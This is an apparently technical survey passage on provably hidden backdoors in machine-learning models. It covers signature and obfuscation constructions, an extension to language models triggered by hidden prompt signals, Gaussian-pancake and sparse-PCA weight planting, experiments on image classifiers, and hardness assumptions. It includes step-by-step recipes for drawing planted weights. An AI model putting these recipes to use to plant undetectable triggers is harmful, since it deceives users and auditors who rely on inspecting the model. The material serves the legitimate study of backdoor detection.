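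These experiments show that the trigger works and leaves accuracy unchanged. They do not test whether anyone could find the backdoor by inspecting the system, where the verifier is a separate block next to the network. Ngo and colleagues list as a limitation that users must be restricted to black-box access. They also propose legitimate uses for the same block, such as proving who owns a model. With valid signatures, their marked classifiers gave the owner's chosen labels for all 100 test images. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 version gave those labels for 14% of the images and the ImageNet version for none.

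### Hiding the verifier with obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues hide the verifier from users who can read every weight. The kind of obfuscation they use, indistinguishability obfuscation, applies to Boolean circuits, which compute with bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient, randomised algorithm with two properties:

- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
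- If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

For example, "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" always gives the same result as "a AND (b OR c)". The second circuit has one gate fewer, but adding an idle gate makes the two the same size. After obfuscation, nobody can feasibly tell which of the two circuits the programmer started with. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to construct such an obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

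This guarantee applies to circuits that compute the same function. It does not directly cover backdoors, because a backdoored classifier and an honest one disagree on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues judged in 2022 that obfuscation's guarantee was too weak to give white-box undetectability.

Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed algorithm PRG that stretches a random seed of λ bits into a string of 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The dishonest trainer draws a secret seed s\*, computes r = PRG(s\*) and builds r, but not s\*, into the circuit. The least significant bits of an input can hold a seed s and a signature. The backdoor activates only if PRG(s) = r and the signature is valid for the rest of the input.

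The proof goes from the planted circuit to the honest one through a circuit whose backdoor can never open:

1. Replace r with a truly random string of 2λ bits. If an efficient algorithm could notice the change after obfuscation, it could also tell the generator's output from random bits, which is impossible by assumption.
2. There are 2<sup>2λ</sup> strings of this length but only 2<sup>λ</sup> seeds, so the chance that any seed produces the random string is at most 2<sup>−λ</sup>. With λ = 128, that is about 3 in 10³⁹. Almost certainly, then, no input opens the backdoor, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one.
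3. Since the two circuits compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart.

The signature prevents anyone who sees one triggered input from copying the seed and using it on other inputs, but it doesn't help hide the backdoor.

In the full procedure, both trainers train a network by any method, convert it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a neural network. The dishonest trainer also inserts the backdoor just before obfuscation. By the theorem, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, and the trained network's output changes at a limited rate as its input changes, then the backdoored network is white-box undetectable with respect to the honest obfuscated one, and its backdoor is non-replicable. For any ε > 0, the dishonest trainer can design the backdoor so that a trigger changes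 each number in the input by at most ε and brings the output to within ε of the chosen value.

The third step of the proof compares two obfuscated circuits, which is why the honest network has to be obfuscated too. The circuits must also be the same size, so the honest trainer has to pad the circuit with idle gates until it is as large as one with a backdoor.

Some restriction of this kind is probably unavoidable. Kalavasis and colleagues consider it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures. For instance, if a procedure always returned the same weights, any change to them would expose the dishonest trainer.

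### Language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models, which continue a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The delivered model contains an honest model and a malicious one. It behaves like the honest model until a prompt contains a secret signal, and then it behaves like the malicious one.

Text has no unimportant final digits that could carry the signal. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that a short message can be hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt (steganography), but they do not build a practical method for doing so. Under that assumption, they prove that the backdoored model is white-box undetectable when compared with an honest language model that has gone through the same obfuscation.

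The paper does not claim non-replicability in this case. The construction for classifiers signs one part of the input and puts the signature in another, and it is unclear how to divide a prompt in the same way. Someone who saw a triggered prompt and knew how to extract the hidden message could reuse it.

### Is an obfuscated network honestly trained?

Under the 2022 definition, any efficient training algorithm can serve as the reference. "Train, then obfuscate" therefore formally counts as honest training, though it is much less clear that anyone would train a network this way.

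Kalavasis and colleagues give protecting trade secrets and training data as the reason for obfuscating a model. Many developers of large language models already keep their weights secret to protect their methods, and answer queries on their own computers. If they could obfuscate a model, they could let customers run it themselves and avoid the cost of answering queries. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code. They acknowledge that obfuscation would not stop attacks that infer private data from a model's answers.

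This argument relies partly on the ideal that an obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond what its user could learn by running it. Barak and colleagues, who introduced indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001, proved that no method can achieve this for every program. By definition, indistinguishability obfuscation is guaranteed only to hide which of several equivalent circuits the company started with. That may protect many trade secrets, but it is not guaranteed to protect any particular one.

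Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this result are contrived, because even they must contain obfuscated circuits. They also describe the constructions as inefficient and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether more efficient, heuristic obfuscation could produce a working version, though the proof would not cover such a version.

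The objection is convincing for networks as companies train them today, since a bank can refuse an obfuscated classifier. But the result is a serious problem for any plan to protect trade secrets by releasing obfuscated models. Under the theorem's assumptions, a customer who accepts such a model cannot rule out a backdoor by any feasible inspection of its weights.

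## How can a backdoor stay hidden when every weight can be inspected?

A bank that refuses obfuscated classifiers can still receive a classifier with a backdoor it cannot recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions in which the backdoored network has the same layout as an honest one, with no signature verifier or other added part. The dishonest trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and changes only how it draws some of the random numbers. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even given every weight and all the training data.

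Both constructions imitate training procedures much simpler than those that companies use today.

### The honest algorithm

The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m features, each of which is a cosine wave of the input. Honest training has three steps:

1. For each feature i, draw d weights from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call this list of weights gᵢ. Also draw a phase bᵢ between 0 and 1.
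2. Compute the feature's value on each training input x as φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)). Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying each weight by the matching number in x and adding up the results.
3. Use the labels to train output weights w₁, …, wₘ.

The finished classifier computes a score and returns its sign:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

Training never changes the hidden layer. The method works because many random cosines together approximate a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls quickly as two inputs move apart. The third step can use any method for training a linear classifier, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

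### A pattern in the random weights

The dishonest trainer first draws a secret list of d numbers, s, as the backdoor key. It then draws each gᵢ from a distribution chosen so that the weights look standard normal but ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ always lies very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. The rest of training is unchanged. The key holder triggers the backdoor by adding s to the input.

Adding s to x changes ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by ⟨gᵢ, s⟩. Inside the cosine, this is some number of full turns plus half a turn. Full turns make no difference, and half a turn reverses the sign:

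cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, s⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

For example, let the key be (2, −2, 0) and one feature's weights be (0.95, 0.20, −1.30), so their dot product is 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5. With the input (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and a phase of 0.1, the feature is cos(2π × 0.355) = −0.613. Adding the key changes the input to (2.3, −1.5, 0.1), and the feature becomes cos(2π × 1.855) = 0.613.

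Every feature changes sign at once, so the score does too, whatever the output weights are. The trainer can therefore leave the third step unchanged.

The products are only close to half-integers, so the flip is not exact. If each product lies within τ of a half-integer, each feature differs from its exact negative by at most 2πτ. Goldwasser and colleagues scale the output weights so that their squares sum to 1. The errors can then shift the score by at most 2πτ√m, so the label flips whenever the original score is further from zero than that.

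This is why the theorem needs a margin assumption, which requires the score on every valid input to be at least some fixed inverse power of m away from zero. The trainer can then choose τ small enough. If the assumption holds only for some inputs, the backdoor still works on those. When a score is very close to zero, its sign is easy to flip anyway, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the key holder could use a standard search for adversarial examples on such inputs.

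### Why nobody can see the pattern

The half-integers stay hidden because of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of k standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either z is completely random, or it depends on y through a secret direction u:

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

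Here u is a vector of k numbers with length 1, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The multiplier γ is at least 2√k. The solver must decide which kind of pairs it has received. It could find u by ordinary regression if it had the whole of γ⟨y, u⟩ + e, but the fractional part alone seems to be of little use.

Backdoor weights use only the lists y whose z is close to ½. For these lists, γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a half-integer, so γu can serve as the key. The lists lie in thin layers at right angles to u, spaced 1/γ apart, which explains the name "Gaussian pancakes". With k = 100 and γ = 20, there are 20 layers per standard deviation, and the distribution along almost any direction other than u looks like an ordinary bell curve. The variance along u is also almost exactly that of an ordinary Gaussian, so searching for directions with unusual variance doesn't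 reveal u.

The proof of undetectability turns a detector of backdoors into a solver for this problem:

1. Suppose an efficient distinguisher can tell planted classifiers from honest ones.
2. Take m lists of weights that are either all standard normal or all from the layered distribution with the same secret key.
3. Draw the phases and train the output weights as usual. This does not require the key.
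4. If the lists were standard normal, the result is an honest classifier. If they were layered, it is a planted one. The distinguisher's verdict therefore reveals which kind of lists they were.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two lattice problems. The first is to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero step between two lattice points. The second is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Both answers may be off by a factor polynomial in the dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm that works on every lattice. Under this assumption, the backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to honest training with random Fourier features.

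Someone with unlimited time could still find the layers by trying every possible direction.

The backdoor remains undetectable even if the trainer reveals the random weights and phases it used. An auditor could repeat the training with them, get exactly the delivered classifier and still have no evidence of cheating. So a proof that the trainer followed every step is not enough unless it also covers the source of the random numbers.

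### How small is the trigger?

The key can be zero in most positions. The trainer draws a key of k numbers, scatters them over k random positions among the d inputs, and gives the remaining positions normally distributed weights. A solver for the scattered problem would also solve the original one, because anyone can add positions with normally distributed weights. For any whole number c, the trainer can use k = d<sup>1/c</sup>, so that the trigger changes d<sup>1/c</sup> numbers and has Euclidean length 2√k = 2d<sup>1/(2c)</sup>.

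| Choice of c, with d = 10,000 | Numbers changed | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 10 | about 2.5 | 3.2 |

A small trigger makes the backdoor easier to find, since the hidden problem has only k dimensions. If the key has only two or three nonzero numbers, an auditor could search for them. The theorem remains true because it fixes c and lets d grow without limit, so k eventually becomes large. For an input of realistic size, the trainer has to use a larger trigger to get any security.

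The trigger is also large compared with the distances over which the classifier's kernel gives inputs a high similarity. The key is at least 2 units long, but two inputs only half a unit apart already have a kernel similarity below 1% of the maximum. Ordinary adversarial examples can flip these classifiers' outputs with smaller changes.

### One triggered input gives away the key

The trigger s is the same for every input, so anyone who has an application from before and after "cleaning" can subtract one from the other to find s, then add it to any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor "highly replicable" and list this as its main drawback compared with the signature construction. They left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

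A leaked key also exposes the trainer. The bank can compute ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for every feature and see that all the results are close to half-integers. If the tolerance τ is 0.1, an honest feature passes this test about one time in five, so the chance that 1,200 of them all pass is about 1 in 10<sup>839</sup>.

The key might leak through ordinary record-keeping. Collins and colleagues point out that anyone who logs the inputs could notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated submissions. They also note that adding s makes sense only if the inputs are continuous numbers and still mean something after the change, which rules out inputs such as a customer's name or address.

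### A working version

The 2022 paper had no implementation of the random Fourier feature backdoor. Collins and colleagues built one in September 2026 to find out whether it required specialised cryptographic tools, and they needed only two standard Python libraries for numerical work.

The hardest part was drawing weights with the hidden layers. The first method draws normal weights and discards any whose product with the key is too far from a half-integer. It kept about 20% of its draws in one test, but it keeps a smaller share as the tolerance shrinks. For keys with 32 or more nonzero numbers and a tight tolerance, it would need 10 to 100 million draws to fill a network of 1,200 features. The second method uses an exact formula to pick a layer and then a point within it, so it discards nothing.

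In the main experiment, the inputs had 64 entries, 10 of the key's entries were nonzero, and the network had m = 1,200 features. The planted classifier was right 68.8% of the time and the honest one 68.4%. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of the predictions, although the theorem guarantees that it flips all of them. It fell short because the program had set the tolerance τ to 0.1, the loosest value that met one of the paper's conditions. This made τ√m about 3.5, far too large for the margin. With τ = 0.001, the key flipped 99.8% of the predictions with the first method and 99.9% with the second.

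A random fake key flipped about half the predictions in all these runs. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the trigger depends on the real key. The result also means that someone without the key could probably flip any one prediction by trying a few random shifts, though the real key works on nearly every input at the first attempt.

Collins and colleagues ran six standard statistical tests to look for traces of the backdoor. Three examined the weights, for example by checking whether they followed a bell curve, and three compared the classifiers' outputs. None showed a significant difference. The main weight and output tests also showed none when the researchers varied the input size from 64 to 128 and the number of nonzero entries in the key from 5 to 40.

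These results are weak evidence of undetectability. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the researchers compared two honest classifiers and again found no significant difference, but this shows only that the tests do not raise false alarms. To show that the tests can catch a backdoor, they would need to try them on a model planted with a known, detectable flaw. None of the tests was designed to find hidden layers, and existing software can generally solve lattice problems with a few dozen dimensions. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes they used have no established cryptographic meaning and that they did not test the hardness of CLWE.

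The experiment shows that the construction works as described and that building it takes only ordinary programming skills, but it does not establish how large the key must be to resist a specialist.

### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction uses ReLU features, which are common in modern networks. A ReLU feature equals ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ from the standard normal distribution. The resulting classifier averages the m features and returns label 1 if the average exceeds a threshold chosen from the data.

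This time the secret key s is a unit vector with fewer than about √d nonzero entries. The dishonest trainer draws weights whose variance is 1 + θ along s and 1 in every direction perpendicular to s. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple λs to the input. This makes the products ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ vary more, which raises the average of their positive parts above the threshold. The trigger can only change the output from −1 to 1.

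Detecting the extra variance is a case of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. When the number of samples is similar to the number of dimensions, some directions vary more than others by chance, so a small planted excess doesn't stand out. Searching every possible set of nonzero positions in the planted direction would find it, but there are far too many sets to try.

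The assumption that sparse PCA is hard rests in turn on the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture concerns n points, where a coin toss determines whether each pair is connected. A clique is a group of points that are all connected to one another. Among a million points, the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40. Suppose someone secretly adds a much larger one. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the addition if the added clique's size grows more slowly than √n.

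The 2022 paper only sketches the proof that the trigger works. The trigger raises the average of the features, but much of that increase can come from making the input longer rather than from the key. The average is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the products. Suppose the original input has length 1, θ is 0.5 and λ is 3. Adding the trigger to the input of the planted network raises the average from about 0.40 to about 1.52. Adding the same vector to the input of an honest network raises it to about 1.26, because the input is longer. The added length therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the increase in the planted network.

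The honest procedures in both constructions also leave the hidden layer at its random values. Most real networks start from random weights but then adjust all of them by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive this training.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues insert their backdoor after training, so it doesn't have to survive the training process. Their attack changes weights in the last layers of a pre-trained image classifier by adding a component along a secret sparse direction, together with Gaussian noise that hides the change. Their reference model is the same benign network with only the noise added.

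A distinguisher may be given the benign network's exact weights. Subtracting them leaves either plain noise or noise with extra variance in one sparse direction, and telling these two cases apart is the sparse PCA problem. If the attack alters several layers, the proof replaces honest layers with planted ones one at a time. A distinguisher that detected the whole change would have to detect at least one of these replacements.

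As the layers grow wider, a distinguisher's advantage must shrink towards zero, but Choudhary and colleagues cannot prove that it becomes negligible. The form of the planted clique conjecture they use is too weak to imply this, and known algorithms solve sparse PCA in less than exponential time.

The noise is guaranteed not to change an input's label only when the benign network classifies that input by a large enough margin. In the experiments, the noisy and benign networks gave the same label to between 97.17% and 99.97% of images, depending on the dataset and the type of network.

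The experiments used three kinds of network and three image datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger could change each colour value by up to 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each result below is an average over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, benign | Accuracy, planted | Trigger success, benign | Trigger success, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
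| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 11.6% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
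| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 in telling the planted networks from the noisy reference networks. Simply measuring accuracy would have worked better on many of the planted networks. The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On house numbers, the reference ResNet-18 networks all scored close to 94.3%, while the planted ones averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Anyone who knew roughly what accuracy to expect could have identified most of these planted networks.

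This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the gap to vanish only as the layers grow wider. But the guarantee had not taken effect at the sizes tested, at least for the two older kinds of network. The Vision Transformers are more worrying because they lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points of accuracy. Even the larger losses would be hard to interpret for a user who downloads a network without knowing how accurate its honest version was.

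The trigger sometimes worked on the benign network too, most often in the ConvNet for house numbers, where it succeeded 28.6% of the time. So some of the attack's measured success there may have little to do with the planted weights. Further training on 1% of the original data cut the trigger's success rate on traffic signs from 60.8% to 21.9% in ResNet-18, but on CIFAR-10 the rate stayed at 99% or above in the ConvNet and the Vision Transformer.

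### Where the hardness assumptions stand in December 2026

A fast enough algorithm for CLWE or sparse PCA would expose the corresponding backdoors. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which an internal version of its Claude model had found. The 2022 hypothesis is about quantum algorithms for lattices, so the result could have undermined it.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that structured lattices have algebraic properties that generic lattices lack, and that these make cryptography more efficient. The best practical attacks did not use this structure and treated both kinds of lattice as equally hard to break. Anthropic's new algorithm uses it to attack lattices built on a family of number systems called power-of-two cyclotomic rings.

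The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n<sup>O(log n)</sup> for a ring of degree n and a fixed number of structured components. This is quasi-polynomial time, which is far faster than exponential time but slower than any fixed power of n.

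The algorithm does not refute the 2022 hypothesis that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm works on every lattice, because it applies to only one structured family and does not run in polynomial time even there. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that mainstream cryptography based on unstructured lattices is secure against quantum computers.

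Collins and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and others that CLWE is at least as hard as Learning With Errors, the older problem that much of lattice cryptography is based on. That proof does not depend on quantum reasoning, so the case that CLWE is hard no longer relies entirely on the 2021 quantum reduction.

The November algorithm is more relevant to some signature backdoors. Researchers have already used Dilithium, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, in a backdoor for image classifiers. The US standard ML-DSA is based on Dilithium and uses structured lattices of this type. The attack is still far from practical against ML-DSA. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version with it would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, though it expects the attack to improve.

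Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, certain logic puzzles cannot be solved in less than exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and according to CIRG, researchers have since used the refutation to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers. The algorithm behind the refutation makes no difference for inputs of practical size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses.

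The refutation does not settle the planted clique conjecture, which does not follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A method that solves logic puzzles in somewhat less than exponential time does not necessarily find planted cliques in polynomial time. Choudhary and colleagues still treated the conjecture as a standard assumption in May 2026.

Planted clique is a weaker foundation than lattices. Researchers can find planted cliques in quasi-polynomial time by searching through small groups of points, but they know of nothing comparable for general lattices. The lattice assumption also has a worst-case guarantee, meaning that anyone who could detect randomly drawn CLWE backdoors could solve the underlying problem on every lattice. The planted clique conjecture is about random graphs, so a method that worked only on typical graphs would refute it.

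## Can a planted model be statistically close to an honest one?

Someone with unlimited computing power could, in principle, detect all the white-box backdoors described so far. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published one for which the planted and honest networks come from nearly the same distribution, so every distinguisher has only a small advantage, however long it runs. The construction works only for an unusual kind of deep network.

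### Triggers that hide a change

Here the key holder makes a comparatively large change to the input that hardly changes the output, whereas with the 2022 triggers a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Choi and Wu (2026) call such pairs of inputs semantic collisions and describe the two kinds of attack as duals of each other. They build semantic collisions by adapting the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. If the products of the weights with the key are close to whole numbers instead of half-integers, adding the key shifts every cosine by almost exactly full turns, so the output barely changes.

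This kind of key would be useless for Snoogle's profile-cleaning service because it cannot turn a refusal into an approval. It is more of a threat to embedding networks, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that programs can compare inputs by the distance between their lists. If a company used these distances to detect altered files, the key holder could alter a file undetected. But the key holder would have little choice over how the alteration looks, because the construction always adds the same random-looking pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger forms of control.

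### What the definition requires

Like the 2022 definition, Definition 6 involves honest training, dishonest training and Activate, the algorithm that applies the key. The inputs are lists of n whole numbers. Write F for an honest network and F̂ for a planted one. The backdoor must meet three conditions:

1. The total variation distance between the distributions of F and F̂, with every weight included, tends to zero as n grows.
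2. For every input x, Activate returns a different input x′ such that ‖F̂(x′) − F̂(x)‖ ≤ δ₀. The largest entry of x′, ignoring signs, may exceed that of x by at most 1.
3. An efficient algorithm that sees every weight of F̂, but not the key, has only a negligible chance of finding two different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other. The entries of both inputs must lie between −B and B.

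The backdoor strength is δ₁/δ₀. If δ₀ is 0.001 and δ₁ is 0.1, the strength is 100, so the key holder can bring two outputs at least 100 times closer together than anyone else can. Bogdanov and colleagues consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1.

The 2022 definition has no such requirement, and one of the 2022 backdoors would fail it. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the random Fourier feature backdoor has a strength below 1, which means an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

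Definition 6 is more lenient in two other respects. The distance between the distributions must shrink towards zero, but it need not be negligible. The definition also has no counterpart to non-replicability, because the outsider in the third condition never sees a triggered input. In the construction, as with random Fourier features, anyone who sees a single input before and after triggering can recover the key.

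### The networks it covers

The honest training procedure has to produce networks that satisfy three constraints.

The first layer must multiply the input by a matrix A of standard normal random numbers that stay fixed during training. A has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, so it compresses n numbers into m. Random compression like this is common in data processing because it roughly preserves distances between data points.

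The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch or shrink distances by no more than fixed factors. Because stretching is limited, inputs that nearly collide after the first layer still nearly collide at the end. The limit on shrinking prevents the later layers from creating new collisions, so any collision an outsider finds must come from the first layer. This constraint rules out the ordinary ReLU but allows the "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01. It also rules out any later layer that compresses its input. Most classifiers compress their input to a few scores at the end, so the theorem does not cover a typical loan classifier.

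The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values 0 to 255 in a digital image. Without this constraint, anyone could find collisions with simple linear algebra. A has more columns than rows, so there are nonzero vectors v with Av = 0, and x and x + v collide exactly. But the entries of v are generally fractions, and rounding them to small whole numbers breaks the collision. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the whole-number requirement and the limited range both matter. If the entries could be arbitrarily large whole numbers, scaling v up before rounding would make the rounding errors matter little.

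### Choosing the secret vector first

The key is a vector z whose entries are all −1 or 1, chosen so that Az is close to zero. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder adds z to the input x. The first layer's outputs for x and x + z are almost the same, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

Finding such a z for a given matrix is hard, so the dishonest trainer picks z first and builds the matrix around it:

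1. Draw each entry of z as −1 or 1 with equal probability.
2. For each row of the matrix, draw a target b from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n.
3. Draw the row a from the standard normal distribution, subject to the condition ⟨a, z⟩ = b.
4. Train the rest of the network as usual, and keep z.

In an honest matrix, the product of a row with z has a standard deviation of √n, so κ limits the planted products to a fraction of their usual size. A smaller κ gives a stronger collision.

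The third step takes one line of arithmetic. The trainer draws an ordinary random row g and adds (b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n times z to it. Suppose z = (1, −1, 1, 1), g = (0.8, −0.3, 1.1, −0.2) and b = 0.1. The product ⟨g, z⟩ is 2.0, so the trainer adds −0.475 times z and gets a = (0.325, 0.175, 0.625, −0.675). The product of this row with z is 0.1, as required.

### Why planting favours some matrices

Each planted row is a normal random row that happens to have a small product with z, and z is itself random. The finished matrix still does not have exactly the honest distribution, because some matrices have more suitable vectors than others. The trainer can arrive at a matrix through any of its suitable vectors, so matrices with more of them are more likely to be produced.

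Suppose there are only four possible models. Three have one trigger each, and the fourth has three. Honest training returns each model with probability 1/4. Planting in effect picks one of the six pairs of a model and one of its triggers, each with equal probability.

| Model | Triggers | Honest probability | Planted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
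| D | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The total variation distance is half of 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4, which is 1/4. A distinguisher achieves an advantage of 1/4 by flagging a model as planted whenever it is given model D. If every model had the same number of triggers, the distance would be zero and planting would be perfectly hidden.

The same holds for the real construction. Let N(A) be the number of ±1 vectors z whose inner products with the rows of A all lie within κ√n of zero. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the planted density of A is its honest density multiplied by N(A), up to a constant. The backdoor is therefore well hidden if N(A) is nearly the same for almost all honest matrices.

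### How much the number of triggers varies

There are 2ⁿ candidate vectors, and a solution must pass a test on each of the m rows. If q is the chance of passing one test, the average number of solutions, N, is E[N] = 2ⁿqᵐ. To measure how much N varies around this average, Bogdanov and colleagues calculate E[N²], the average number of pairs of solutions. If the two vectors in every pair passed or failed independently, E[N²] would equal E[N]², and N would not vary.

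Their results are slightly correlated. Let ρ be the number of positions where the two vectors agree minus the number where they disagree, all divided by n. The correlation raises the chance that both pass a given row by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over m rows, the factor is at most (1 − ρ²)<sup>−m/2</sup>, or about 1 + mρ²/2 when ρ is small. For two random vectors, ρ² is 1/n on average, so a typical pair contributes an excess over 1 of about m/(2n).

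Vectors that agree in most positions are much more strongly correlated, but there are few such pairs. Most of the variation comes from pairs that are almost unrelated, because there are so many of them. Allowing for all the pairs, Bogdanov and colleagues show that when κ is a suitable constant times 2<sup>−n/m</sup>,

E[N²] / E[N]² ≤ 1 + O((m/n) log(n/m) + e<sup>−Cm</sup>)

for some constant C > 0. A standard inequality turns this into a bound on the distance:

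total variation distance ≤ √(½ ln(E[N²] / E[N]²))

In the example with four models, the average number of triggers is 1.5 and the average of its square is 3. The ratio of the average square to the square of the average is 4/3, so the bound is 0.38, compared with a true distance of 0.25. For the real construction, the distance is at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. It tends to zero if the first layer compresses more and more strongly as the networks grow.

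### Why nobody else can find a collision

Honest matrices have suitable vectors for κ down to about 2<sup>−n/m</sup>, but the best efficient algorithms find them only down to about √(m/n). If n is 100 times m, vectors exist with κ near 10<sup>−30</sup>, while the algorithms find only those with κ down to about 0.1. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that efficient algorithms cannot do much better if standard lattice problems are hard. Their proof needs n to be far larger than m and does not cover a fixed ratio between the two.

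This hardness result is about honest matrices, but an outsider who attacks the backdoor has a planted one. The bound on E[N²] extends the result to planted matrices, because it implies that an algorithm that succeeds on them with probability p succeeds on honest ones with probability at least roughly p². If p is not negligible, neither is p², and the algorithm would break the lattice assumption. A small total variation distance would not be enough to extend the result, because an algorithm might succeed on 1% of planted matrices and on no honest ones.

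### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 7 puts these parts together for a network with d layers. Let α be the slope of the leaky ReLU. The condition number of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector divided by the least, and γ is the largest condition number allowed after the first layer. The width m must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, but more slowly than n itself. Under the lattice assumption, every efficient training procedure that satisfies the three constraints has a statistically undetectable backdoor whose strength is at least of the order of

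α<sup>d</sup> · 2<sup>n/m</sup> / (√n · m<sup>1/2+ε</sup> · γ<sup>d−1</sup>)

for any ε > 0. The strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m, but every additional layer can reduce it by a factor of γ/α. Take 10,000 inputs, a first layer with 100 rows, ten layers in all, a slope of 0.01 and perfectly conditioned matrices (γ = 1). With ε = 1/2, and ignoring the constant that the formula leaves out, the strength is about a million. Without the factor for depth it would be about 10<sup>26</sup>.

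### A test that catches some of the planted networks

No test can have an advantage much greater than √(m/n), and Bogdanov and colleagues found a simple test that comes close to this bound. It computes the squared norm of the first-layer matrix, which is the sum of the squares of its entries.

In an honest matrix, each of the mn entries is a standard normal number whose square is 1 on average, so the squared norm is mn on average. A planted row has almost no component in the direction of z, because the trainer has forced its product with z to be close to zero. That component adds 1 on average to the squared norm of an honest row, so planting reduces the squared norm by about 1 per row, or about m for the whole matrix.

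The standard deviation of the squared norm is √(2mn), so the shift is

m / √(2mn) = √(m/(2n)) standard deviations

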